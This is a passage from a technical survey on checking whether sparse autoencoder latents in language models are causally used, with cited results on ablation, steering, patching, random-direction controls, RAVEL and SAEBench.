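*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a particular context. Neither conclusion necessarily holds for other inputs, where another feature might compensate. Steering may also bypass the earlier computation that normally produces the feature.

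### Keeping the reconstruction error out of the comparison

The four formulas edit the original activation. If researchers instead replace it with an edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE failed to reproduce. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −1.0 in the intact model, −1.4 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and −1.5 when the researchers also ablate a latent. Comparing the last figure with the first suggests that the latent has an effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowered the log-probability by only 0.1, from −1.4 to −1.5.

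One solution is to keep the error in place. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this by adding only the difference between two reconstructions:

x′ = x + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here z and z′ are the latent activations before and after the edit, and Dec is the decoder. With a linear decoder, this gives the ablation and patching formulas above.

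The other solution is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction in both conditions. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) did this in a two-layer transformer, passing the first layer's output through the SAE and fixing chosen latents at set values in the same run.

Keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations also keeps any part of the feature that the SAE missed, so ablation may remove only some of the feature. Leaving the error out of both the ablated and unablated runs makes the comparison fair, but the SAE's reconstruction has already degraded the model in both runs.

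### What correlations leave open

Researchers usually look for latents that are more active when the model behaves in a certain way, then steer or ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that the correlation between a latent's activity and a behavior does not in general determine what intervening on the latent will do.

They study an intervention's first-order effect, which they call its attribution:

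α = average over prompts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

Δ(x) is the edit, x′ − x, and the gradient ∇F(x) measures how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass computes the gradient for a prompt. Multiplying that gradient by the edit for each latent then estimates how much the edit changes the output, without running the model again for each latent.

Correlations between activations and outputs on natural prompts don't determine how steering changes the output, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose x₂ = 0 on every natural prompt, and one model outputs x₁ while another outputs x₁ + 5x₂. Their outputs on these prompts are identical, so any correlation between activations and outputs is the same in both models. Steering along the direction (0.6, 0.8) affects them differently. The first model's gradient is (1, 0), so its output changes at a rate of 0.6. The second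 model's gradient is (1, 5), so its output changes at a rate of 0.6 + 4 = 4.6. If the 5 were −5, the rate would be −3.4, and the outputs on natural prompts would still be the same.

The general proof covers any statistic computed only from natural activations and outputs, including rank tests, differences between group averages and the coefficients of linear probes. If the average edit is not a combination of differences between natural activations, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof allows the rest of the network to be almost any smooth function. A real network is one particular function, and researchers who have its weights can compute the gradient, so the result limits only what they can infer from correlations.

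In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the condition held almost completely. They compared prompts in groups of at most 11, with the same task, answer and length within each group. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations differed. This is partly because the groups were small, since 11 points can vary in at most 10 dimensions and each model's activations had at least 768.

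### Why a regression can give the wrong answer

The natural way to turn a correlation into a prediction is to fit a linear probe. Its slope says how much the output tends to rise as the activation moves along the latent's direction, and multiplying the slope by the average edit gives a predicted effect. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between this prediction and the attribution is the sum of three parts. They give a small example of each:

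- **Curvature:** The output is x³, and the natural activations are −1 and 1. A line through the two points has slope 1, but the output's local slope is 3 at both.
- **Correlated coordinates:** Two coordinates are always equal, and the network uses only the second. A probe on the first finds a slope of 1, but editing the first alone does nothing.
- **Edits that vary with sensitivity:** The output is x²/4, the natural activations are 0 and 2, and the intervention sets x to 0. At 2 the edit is −2 and the local slope is 1, while at 0 both are zero, so the attribution is −1. The probe multiplies the average edit, −1, by its slope of 1/2 and predicts −1/2.

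The last example also shows why gradients are reliable only for small enough edits. Ablating the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one of the two prompts, for an average effect of −1/2. The probe's prediction is exactly right, but the attribution is twice the true effect because the slope shrinks as the feature's activation falls from 2 to 0. Gradient predictions therefore need checking against real interventions.

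### Gradient predictions and real interventions

Guo and colleagues ran those checks on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one public SAE for each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. Each probe read only the last token of the prompt.

The probes greatly overstated the latents' effects. For latents chosen by FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe coefficient. For latents chosen for their large coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. Simulated sampling noise did not produce gaps this large.

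The attribution had the same sign as the small-step steering effect in all 380 cases, and almost exactly the same size. This mostly checks that the calculations are correct, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. The steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Ablation is a harder test, because the size of the intervention depends on how strongly the latent fires.

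| Predicting single-latent ablations | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient has the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe has the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Gradient's correlation with the real effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Probe's correlation with the real effect | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probes did worse than chance because they often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for any latent that is inactive on that token, even if the latent matters earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over tokens avoided nearly all of these zeros, but their sign still differed from the attribution's in 16 to 54% of cases. The gradient's advantage is therefore real but smaller than it appears in the table. On the Gemma models, the gradient usually gave the right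 sign but only a rough estimate of the size.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353. Ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. The example is only an illustration, since it had to come from a task on which selection by attribution had beaten FDFI.

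Attribution is also useful for choosing latents to change. On held-out prompts, ablating sets of latents selected by attribution had larger effects than ablating sets selected by correlation, in all 28 combinations of model and task. The advantage over FDFI was less certain, because its confidence interval included zero. Selecting latents for their effects should favour latents with large effects, so these results don't show that the chosen latents are coherent or atomic.

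### Latents that never fire for their feature

Ablating a latent has no effect if the latent doesn't fire, even if it points in exactly the right direction. Bal tested this in the toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions, by presenting each feature alone and ablating the latent with the closest decoder direction. In a good SAE, with 4 active latents, 2 of the 22 closest latents had no effect because they never fired for their feature. In a degraded SAE, with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 never fired.

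Bal describes those 17 in the abstract as passing a matching threshold of 0.9 cosine similarity. But SAEs with 13 active latents had matched only about 11% of features at that threshold, so most of the 17 were probably poor matches. Bal then retrained both SAEs, controlling randomness more tightly. After retraining, 18 of the degraded SAE's 22 closest latents passed the threshold, and 3 of the 18 never fired. The good SAE again had 2 of 22, which are more surprising than the original 17 because their cosine similarities were above 0.999.

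This happens because the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single latent for the line. Suppose feature 1 points in the latent's direction, d, and feature 8 points in the direction −d. Feature 1 gives the encoder a reading of 1, so the latent fires. Feature 8 gives a reading of −1, which ReLU sets to zero, so ablating the latent when feature 8 is present changes nothing. But subtracting d from the activation adds −d, which is feature 8's direction. When Bal did this, the network's output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

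Someone monitoring this latent would never see feature 8, but could use the same latent to produce it. However, this result depends on Bal ignoring the sign of the similarity when matching latents to features, and on the steering forcing the latent to a negative value that the SAE never produces. If the sign counts, the latent matches feature 1 and not feature 8.

Bal also tried the test on a public SAE for GPT-2, with 83 hand-written concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a latent that passed, and 1 of the 7 latents never fired. With so few latents, the true share that never fire could be anywhere from about 3% to 51%. Bal estimated each concept direction only roughly, from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

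### Redundant latents

Ablating a latent that fires may have no effect if other latents carry the same information. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided ablation for this reason in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. One cause is feature splitting, and another is that the model can store the same information at several tokens and recover it from one if it is removed from another.

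A null result for one latent is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature. The better test is to ablate related latents together, at every token where they fire. Adding up single-latent predictions is unreliable. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues' gradients predicted that ablating a set of ten latents would raise the log-probability of "Italian" by 0.32 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.07.

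Changing several features at once also causes a larger disturbance than changing one, so its effect should be compared with that of another disturbance of the same size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tested three latents in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting a fixed amount of one direction left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but subtracting the same amount of all three sometimes replaced the content with placeholders such as "Vc. 100+".

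Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found these placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs. Random directions that disturbed the activations about as much produced them in 6 of 2,400 outputs, and five other triples of latents, matched for size, produced them in none of 360. They conclude that the three latents can substitute for one another, but that the model needs at least some of them to write meaningful content.

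This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The detector looks for a narrow kind of placeholder, such as "Vc. 100+", so it would miss other ways of losing content. On a more general measure of broken text, which includes looping words, the other triples affected 8 to 54% of outputs, compared with 4% for the triple in question. Subtracting a fixed amount is also negative steering rather than ablation, because the subtraction continues after the latent's contribution has reached zero.

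The result was clearer in a repeat on Gemma-2-2B-it, where adding three directions together broke 58% of outputs on ordinary tasks. Adding the same amount of just one of them broke none, and adding random directions the same size as the three combined broke about 2%. So latents can have a joint effect that tests of single latents miss, but this experiment doesn't show that the model needs these latents.

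### Steering outside the normal range

Steering avoids the redundancy problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. But a large enough addition produces activations that no natural prompt would, and the network's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally uses the direction.

Guo and colleagues measured how well gradient predictions hold up as pushes get larger. When they pushed each latent chosen by FDFI by the largest activation it reached in their data, the predictions had the right sign for 95 to 98% of latents. At five times that distance, they were off by more than half for 65 to 74% of latents. Large pushes can still be informative, but their effects can't be assumed to hold for small ones.

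Testing only one step size can also make a latent's label look better than it is. One of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen latents fires on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". If "disclaimers" were a complete label, adding the latent's direction should keep them common. They appeared in 87.5% of unsteered answers to questions about the model's identity, but in only 34% after a step of 500 and in none after a step of 1,000. Instead, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. For comparison, the typical activation vector had a length of about 1,600.

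That second voice was partly degraded text. After the push of 500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 before. A standard check for looping words and very short outputs flagged none of them. A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a cleaner result. A negative push reduced disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6% to 100%, while 89% of the text remained intact. It's unclear how common such switches are, because a screen of 50 Qwen latents found no other coherent ones.

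The appropriate control is to try several step sizes, report how they compare with the latent's natural activations, and check the generated text for repeated phrases as well as words. Patching avoids extreme values for a single latent because each value comes from a real prompt, but the combination with the other latents may still be unnatural.

### Comparing with other directions

Almost any direction changes the output if the push is large enough. Danilov and colleagues interpreted a steered latent only if it had a consistent effect, meaning that a language model could identify the effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups of tests. They then tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, with pushes scaled to match those for real latents. The random directions passed 72%, 60% and 40% of the time, respectively.

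Latents and random directions differed more in their effects. Danilov and colleagues could not assign a distinct effect to 69 to 85% of the random directions that passed, compared with 21 to 26% of the latents. Some latents made a character behave like an AI assistant, but no random direction did. Such latents made up only 1 to 7% of those that passed in each layer, so a larger random sample might have included a direction with this effect.

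Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, used random directions to check the claim that suppressing certain latents stops a model from revealing personal information. They trained three models on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each model, layer and type of information, they chose the latent whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the private text. They then repeated each edit at the same tokens and with the same length, but in a random direction.

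Of the 36 cases, 17 looked successful by log-probability alone. Only one of those also pushed the private tokens down the model's ranking of likely next tokens and had at least five times the effect of the random direction on both measures. The fivefold threshold is strict, but lowering it to twofold added only two cases.

A random direction of the right length can still be too easy a comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to most directions the network uses, so later layers may hardly respond. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried decoder directions from other latents in the same SAE. At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the latent chosen for names had a much larger effect than the random directions, but 14 of 20 directions from other latents had an even larger effect.

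The one successful case, for names at layer 16 of the same model, also passed this harder test. None of the directions from 20 other latents performed nearly as well, and the model's scores on medical and general knowledge tests changed by at most one percentage point. In two of the failed cases, the edit lowered the models' scores by 12 to 34 points.

Lee and colleagues' other test is less convincing. They measured how much more likely a private detail was when the text contained it than when the text contained a different one, then how much of this difference remained after ablating a latent or making a random edit. They called a latent indistinguishable from a random edit if the two remaining differences were within a factor of two of each other, which was true of 146 of 150 latents. But if ablating a latent removed a third of the difference and the random edit removed none, the ratio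 would be 0.67 and the latent would still count as indistinguishable. Comparing the amounts removed would be a more sensitive test.

Two edits of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) controls for this in a study that steers with directions computed from contrasting examples instead of SAE latents. It scales random directions until they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. A second control repeats the procedure with shuffled labels. The real directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, on the study's scale, while the controls had almost no effect. Researchers could also use the random-direction control for SAE latents, and the shuffled-label control when they use labelled prompts to choose which latents to steer.

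## Whether a feature's effects are specific and consistent

A latent can affect the output more than any random direction and still not have the effect its label suggests. If a latent captures a city's country, changing the latent should change the country the model names without changing the city's language or continent, and it should do so in more than one prompt. This test checks the latent's label and its use together.

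### Moving Paris to Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built such a test from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test latents for a city's country, they used patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt that mentions Tokyo, and record the values of those latents.
2. Run it on a prompt about Paris, with the latents set to their Tokyo values.
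3. If the prompt asks for the country Paris is in, the answer should change from France to Japan.
4. If the prompt asks for the language or continent, the answer should still be French or Europe.

The cause score is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes to Japan. The isolation score is the share of other prompts on which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two:

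Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

This average can make a poor method look better than it is. The test generally uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score 100% on isolation, about 0% on cause and about 50% overall. In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, an SAE with 16,384 latents scored 48.6% on new cities and other entities, and 46.8% on new prompt wordings. Replacing the whole activation vector scored about 40%. The best method, which learns its own directions from examples of the desired answers, scored 60.1% and 65.6% respectively. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes the city test, also found that replacing the whole vector fails, because the edit has to leave the other attributes unchanged.

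The SAE did poorly partly because of how Huang and colleagues chose the latents. They trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute and kept the latents with large enough weights, so they may have missed latents that the model uses. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues chose latents by their effects. They trained a mask that determines, for each latent, whether Paris keeps its own value or takes Tokyo's. They used 7,000 training examples, half requiring the answer to change and half requiring it to stay the same, and scored the mask on 3,000 others. A supervised method that learned both directions and a mask scored 0.87 on this version, although it trained for five times as long.

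A mask can select thousands of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to find latents for a city's country in three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. The mask selected 12,900 latents in a ReLU SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE. Many of them rarely fired on the test prompts and may be in the mask only because training had no reason to exclude them. Still, a good score from so many latents shows that the dictionary can separate country from other attributes, but not that any one latent represents country. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random weights do about as well on such edits as fully trained ones.

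A low isolation score can reflect how the network works rather than a flaw in the dictionary. Huang and colleagues found that none of five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. The network may compute a city's language partly from its country. In that case, changing Paris's country to Japan in the model should also make it more likely to give the city's language as Japanese, and a dictionary that prevented this would misrepresent the network. Isolation also depends on the layer. For the best method's country directions, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

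### Latents that track inputs and latents that drive outputs

RAVEL needs labelled facts, which most latents don't have. Another approach is to compare the words that activate a latent with the words that it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, the conversion of activations into token scores, directly to a latent's decoder direction. The 20 tokens with the highest scores serve as a rough guide to what the latent promotes. They then defined two measures:

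- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The output score measures how much a strong push along the latent's direction raises the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Each probability is multiplied by 1 − r/V, where r is the token's rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

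Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between scored low on both.

A latent at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Its top tokens were all forms of "hair", and moderate steering with it made the model continue a sentence with "her hair a mess". Another latent, at layer 8, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It activated on the word "primary", but strong steering with it made the model repeat "school".

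Arad and colleagues count the "primary" latent as a steering failure, which is fair if the goal is to make the model write "primary". But the result is fairly good evidence that later layers use the latent. "School" often follows "primary", so the model behaved as if it had just read the word that the latent detects. A low output score therefore doesn't show that later layers ignore a latent, since the latent may promote tokens other than its own top tokens.

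The output score does help to choose latents for steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This comparison is partly circular, because the score and the outcome both measure whether the model produces the same 20 tokens. On AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, filtering raised performance from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to scores published with AxBench, not to these unfiltered results.

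*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents whose activity best tracks a behaviour are not the best set to steer with. Latents whose directions resemble that of a linear probe for the behaviour tend to work about equally well, so selecting by activity may leave out useful latents produced by feature splitting. Later layers can be harder to steer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model did not respond to any push in the range tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

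### Explanations of what a latent does

The usual auto-interpretability scores test whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, added a test of whether the explanation predicts the latent's effect on the model's output. They had the model write text while they amplified the latent, and repeated this for two other latents chosen at random. A language model then read the explanation and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They adjusted the amplification so that each latent changed the model's next-token predictions by about the same amount, which prevents the judging model from choosing a set just because its text is the most disrupted.

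One study compared three sources of explanations for a latent: the passages that activate it most strongly, the tokens that the logit lens gives for its direction, and the tokens whose scores rise or fall most when it is amplified. Explanations from activating passages usually predicted better when the latent fires, and explanations from tokens usually predicted its effect better. The gaps were often large, reaching 15 to 30%. Combining the sources gave the best results on both tests in most cases, with a gain of 6 to 10% over the best single source for Gemma-2.

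One latent fires mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. A label based on only its inputs or only its effects would be misleading, but the two together suggest that the latent supports phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When a latent's inputs and effects don't match, it may therefore be one step in a computation rather than mislabeled.

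The output test is fairly easy to pass, because the judge only has to tell the latent from two random ones. If amplifying the latent promoted war and several unrelated topics, an explanation that mentioned war would probably still pass. The test checks whether an explanation fits but, unlike RAVEL, doesn't check for side effects.

### The same latent in many contexts

None of these tests shows whether a latent does the same thing every time it fires. Hoang and colleagues studied this by removing one latent at a time from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and recording how every token's score changed. They used the three SAEs mentioned above, all trained on activations after layer 12, and five tasks:

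- Sequence copying: the prompt repeats a string of random words, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- Word content: the prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model has to find a pair in a list and give its label.
- Invented rules: the prompt gives rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them.
- Translation: the model has to translate a word after seeing examples in the same format.
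- City and country: the model has to name a city's country, using RAVEL's prompts.

The researchers borrow a distinction from programming between a value, which is stored information, and a pointer, which indicates where to find it. A latent for France would be value-like. A latent that helps copy whatever came next the last time the current word appeared would be pointer-like, because the word it helps produce depends on the prompt. Copying, word content and invented rules are the pointer-like tasks, and translation is a mixture. For these four tasks, the researchers chose latents that fired on at least 90% of the examples, and on most queries in nearly every family of prompts. That gave 4 to 78 latents for each combination of task and SAE. For the value-like latents, they used those selected by the RAVEL mask.

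A shared prompt format could by itself produce consistent activity, so the researchers first removed all the latents in each pointer-like group at once. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, and always by more than the average fall from removing controls, which were other latents that were about as active. For the invented rules, removing 20 latents of the Matryoshka SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 17.9%, while removing controls left it at 92.1% on average. The smallest fall was for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy dropped to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. Most of these groups clearly matter, but removing a whole group doesn't show that every latent in it matters.

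The researchers then compared the effects of individual latents across contexts. They represented each effect as a vector of changes in token scores, scaled to length 1. They counted a latent as having one consistent direction if the average cosine similarity between its effects was at least 0.8. If not, they checked for other patterns, such as effects that lie almost entirely within a few dimensions.

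| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like and translation, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents analysed | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 14% | 36% | 30% |
| Other simple pattern | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Diffuse | 31% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| No pattern assigned | 67% | 62% | 38% | 43% |

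Almost no latent had the same effect on the output in every context. The effects of value-like latents were limited to a few dimensions much more often than those of pointer-like latents, but they were no more likely to lie along a single direction. These comparisons leave out the 40 to 59% of selected value-like latents that had too few usable contexts. The two groups were also selected differently, which could explain some of the difference between them.

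The method may overstate the inconsistency. It includes every effect above numerical zero and scales them all to the same length, so a context where removing the latent hardly mattered counts as much as one where it changed the answer. Rounding could also explain much of a very small effect's direction. A separate flag marks latents whose effects vary greatly in size, but it doesn't change their assigned pattern.

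### When an inconsistent effect is the right one

Varying effects aren't evidence of a fault in a pointer-like latent. Suppose a copying latent works perfectly. Removing it lowers the score of "enlarged" by 2 in a prompt where "enlarged" is the answer, and the score of "apple" by 2 in a prompt where "apple" is the answer. The two effects have a cosine similarity of 0, although the latent served the same function both times. Across many prompts with different answers, its effects would look diffuse. Hoang and colleagues make a similar argument.

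But a latent with no coherent function could look diffuse too, so we can't use this result to tell good pointer-like latents from bad ones. A better measure would be the change in the correct answer's score, whatever that answer is. Removing a copying latent should lower that score in nearly every copying prompt and have little effect elsewhere. RAVEL's cause score already works this way, since the expected answer is Japan when the other city is Tokyo and Egypt when it is Cairo. The group removals also work this way, but Hoang and colleagues did not report the same measure for single latents.

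There is less reason for the effects of value-like latents to vary, because a latent for France should affect much the same words each time. Some variation is still reasonable. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a latent might favour other countries in one prompt and other languages in another, depending on what the prompt asks. Effects confined to a few dimensions would fit this account, but effects spread across many dimensions are harder to reconcile with a simple label. In either case, steering with a single fixed direction is likely to have side effects.

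### Latents as steps in a computation

If latents work together, a full account of them must also include their connections. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find these connections and describes part of a model's computation as a causal graph of latents. An arrow from latent A to latent B means that changing A changes B, which in turn affects the output. This is more specific than showing that A and B each matter, because it also predicts what removing A should do to B.

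They also used latents to edit a classifier. Suppose a classifier should identify people's professions but has learned to rely partly on gender, because the two were correlated in its training data. Someone who can recognise the gender latents can ablate them and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that ablation makes this a harder test than RAVEL. Patching a few influential latents may change an answer even when many others carry the same concept, but ablation must cover all of them to remove the concept completely.

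A successful edit is good evidence that the latents' effects are specific, because the researcher predicts the result from the latents' labels. It is weaker evidence that the latents are atomic. If every later step in a task needs both "blue" and "square", a graph with one "blue square" latent could predict the effects of ablation as well as a graph with a separate latent for each. SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test automates this kind of edit, but Chanin showed that it can rank trained dictionaries above a perfect one.

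### Every check on one model

Few studies apply all of these checks to the same latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) does so for PolarBERT, a model that processes data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head estimates where the neutrino came from using only those numbers. If an intervention removes information from the summary, the direction head therefore can't recover it from another token, as a language model might.

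The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries. They divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidates, confirming them and testing their effects. A latent had to pass three stages, with thresholds fixed in advance:

1. **Association:** The latent's AUROC for some property of the events must be at least 0.75. AUROC is the chance that the latent is more active on a random event with the property than on one without it, so 0.5 is chance level. The researchers then check the result on new events.
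2. **Selectivity:** The latent must still separate the two kinds of event after the researchers match them on other variables, including total brightness, the number of light pulses and the neutrino's true direction.
3. **Causal effect:** Removing the latent must change the output by a minimum amount, and by at least two standard deviations more than removing 20 control latents that fire about as often. For the direction head, the effect must also be larger on events with the property than on those without it.

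Most latents matched none of the properties tested. The researchers list 13 leading candidates for two properties, "clean" events and events dominated by pulses that are more prone to noise. Only two candidates reached an AUROC of 0.75, and both survived the matching. They kept a third, with an AUROC of 0.70, as a secondary result because it also survived. None of the three had a causal effect on the direction head.

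The null result is convincing. Removing the best latent, which fires on bright, clean events, increased the average error in direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls. By contrast, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56 degrees. Removing 194 latents that become less active as events get noisier also had no effect, so the information wasn't simply spread across similar latents. Setting the latents to values from the opposite kind of event had no effect either.

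Removing a latent that had failed the selectivity stage, or moving it too far above or below its normal value, increased the error on clean events by 11 to 15 degrees. The latent's average activity rises with brightness, but its activity barely distinguishes bright events from dim ones, and nobody could label it well. The direction head nevertheless depended on this latent and did not use the ones with clear labels.

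The researchers then trained a second small network on the same summaries, this time to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-clean latent did change this network's output, raising the predicted error by roughly a third, far more than removing the controls did. The equivalent latents in three other SAEs had the same kind of effect. Removing the latent for noisy events lowered the predicted error, as expected, but the effect passed the threshold in only one of the three SAEs that had such a latent. The researchers tested the secondary latent only together with the bright-clean one, and removing both had almost the same effect as removing the bright-clean latent alone.

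This second result is expected, since bright, clean events should be easier to reconstruct, and the researchers treat it as a positive control. It shows that their interventions were strong enough to have an effect. It also means that calling a feature "used by the network" is incomplete without saying which part of the network or which task uses it. In a language model, a latent that has no effect on one task may still matter for another.

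Linear probes helped identify what the dictionary had missed. A probe that used all 256 numbers separated events with large errors from those with small ones, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for that property. The latents' failure on these tests therefore did not mean that the summaries lacked information about the model's likely error.

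## Performance on tasks compared with simpler methods

In the neutrino study, a linear probe found information that no single latent captured. Comparisons like this have become a common way to judge SAEs. The argument is that if a dictionary contains the network's own units, it should outperform methods that don't use those units on tasks where they matter, such as detecting a concept or steering the model's output.

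Task performance alone doesn't settle whether a dictionary has found the units the network uses. A correct dictionary may offer no advantage over a linear probe, because a probe with enough labelled examples can find a good direction for a concept whether or not that direction is one of the network's units. An incorrect dictionary may still be useful, since a "blue square" latent is ideal for finding blue squares even if the network represents colour and shape separately. In an extreme case, the frozen random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues edited facts about as well as trained ones.

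### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare SAEs with one another. They scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from about 20 to 1,000, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Four of the eight metrics are loss recovered, an auto-interpretability score, absorption and the RAVEL test. The other four are closer to practical tasks:

- Sparse probing: find the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and train a classifier on those latents alone. The main results use a single latent.
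- Spurious correlation removal: train a classifier on data where, for example, every professor is male and every nurse female, then ablate the latents most tied to gender. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that this closes between the biased classifier and one trained on the right concept. If the two classifiers score 60% and 90%, and ablation raises the first to 75%, the score is 0.5.
- Targeted probe perturbation: ablate the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's classifier minus the average loss for the other classes.
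- Unlearning: find latents that fire often on a biology corpus and rarely on Wikipedia, and force them to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

SAEs that reconstructed better at a given L0 did not reliably score better on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when L0 was below 100. Yet the largest Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 between 40 and 200, did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. They led by 30 to 40% on some metrics, notably absorption and spurious correlation removal.

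Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents had similarly mixed effects. It generally improved loss recovered and auto-interpretability, but it worsened absorption and, for most designs, spurious correlation removal. For Matryoshka SAEs, however, absorption worsened only slightly and spurious correlation removal generally improved. Someone who chose a dictionary by how well it reconstructs and how readable its latents are could therefore pick one that separates concepts less well.

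The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and their lead on spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M. Chanin's synthetic tests also cast doubt on two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Their first place on SynthSAEBench is better evidence for the design.

SAEBench mostly ranks SAEs against each other, which can't show that any of them is worth using. All the SAEs clearly beat a sparse probe that uses the model's raw activations instead of SAE latents, but that is a weak comparison. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks.

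### Probing with poor data

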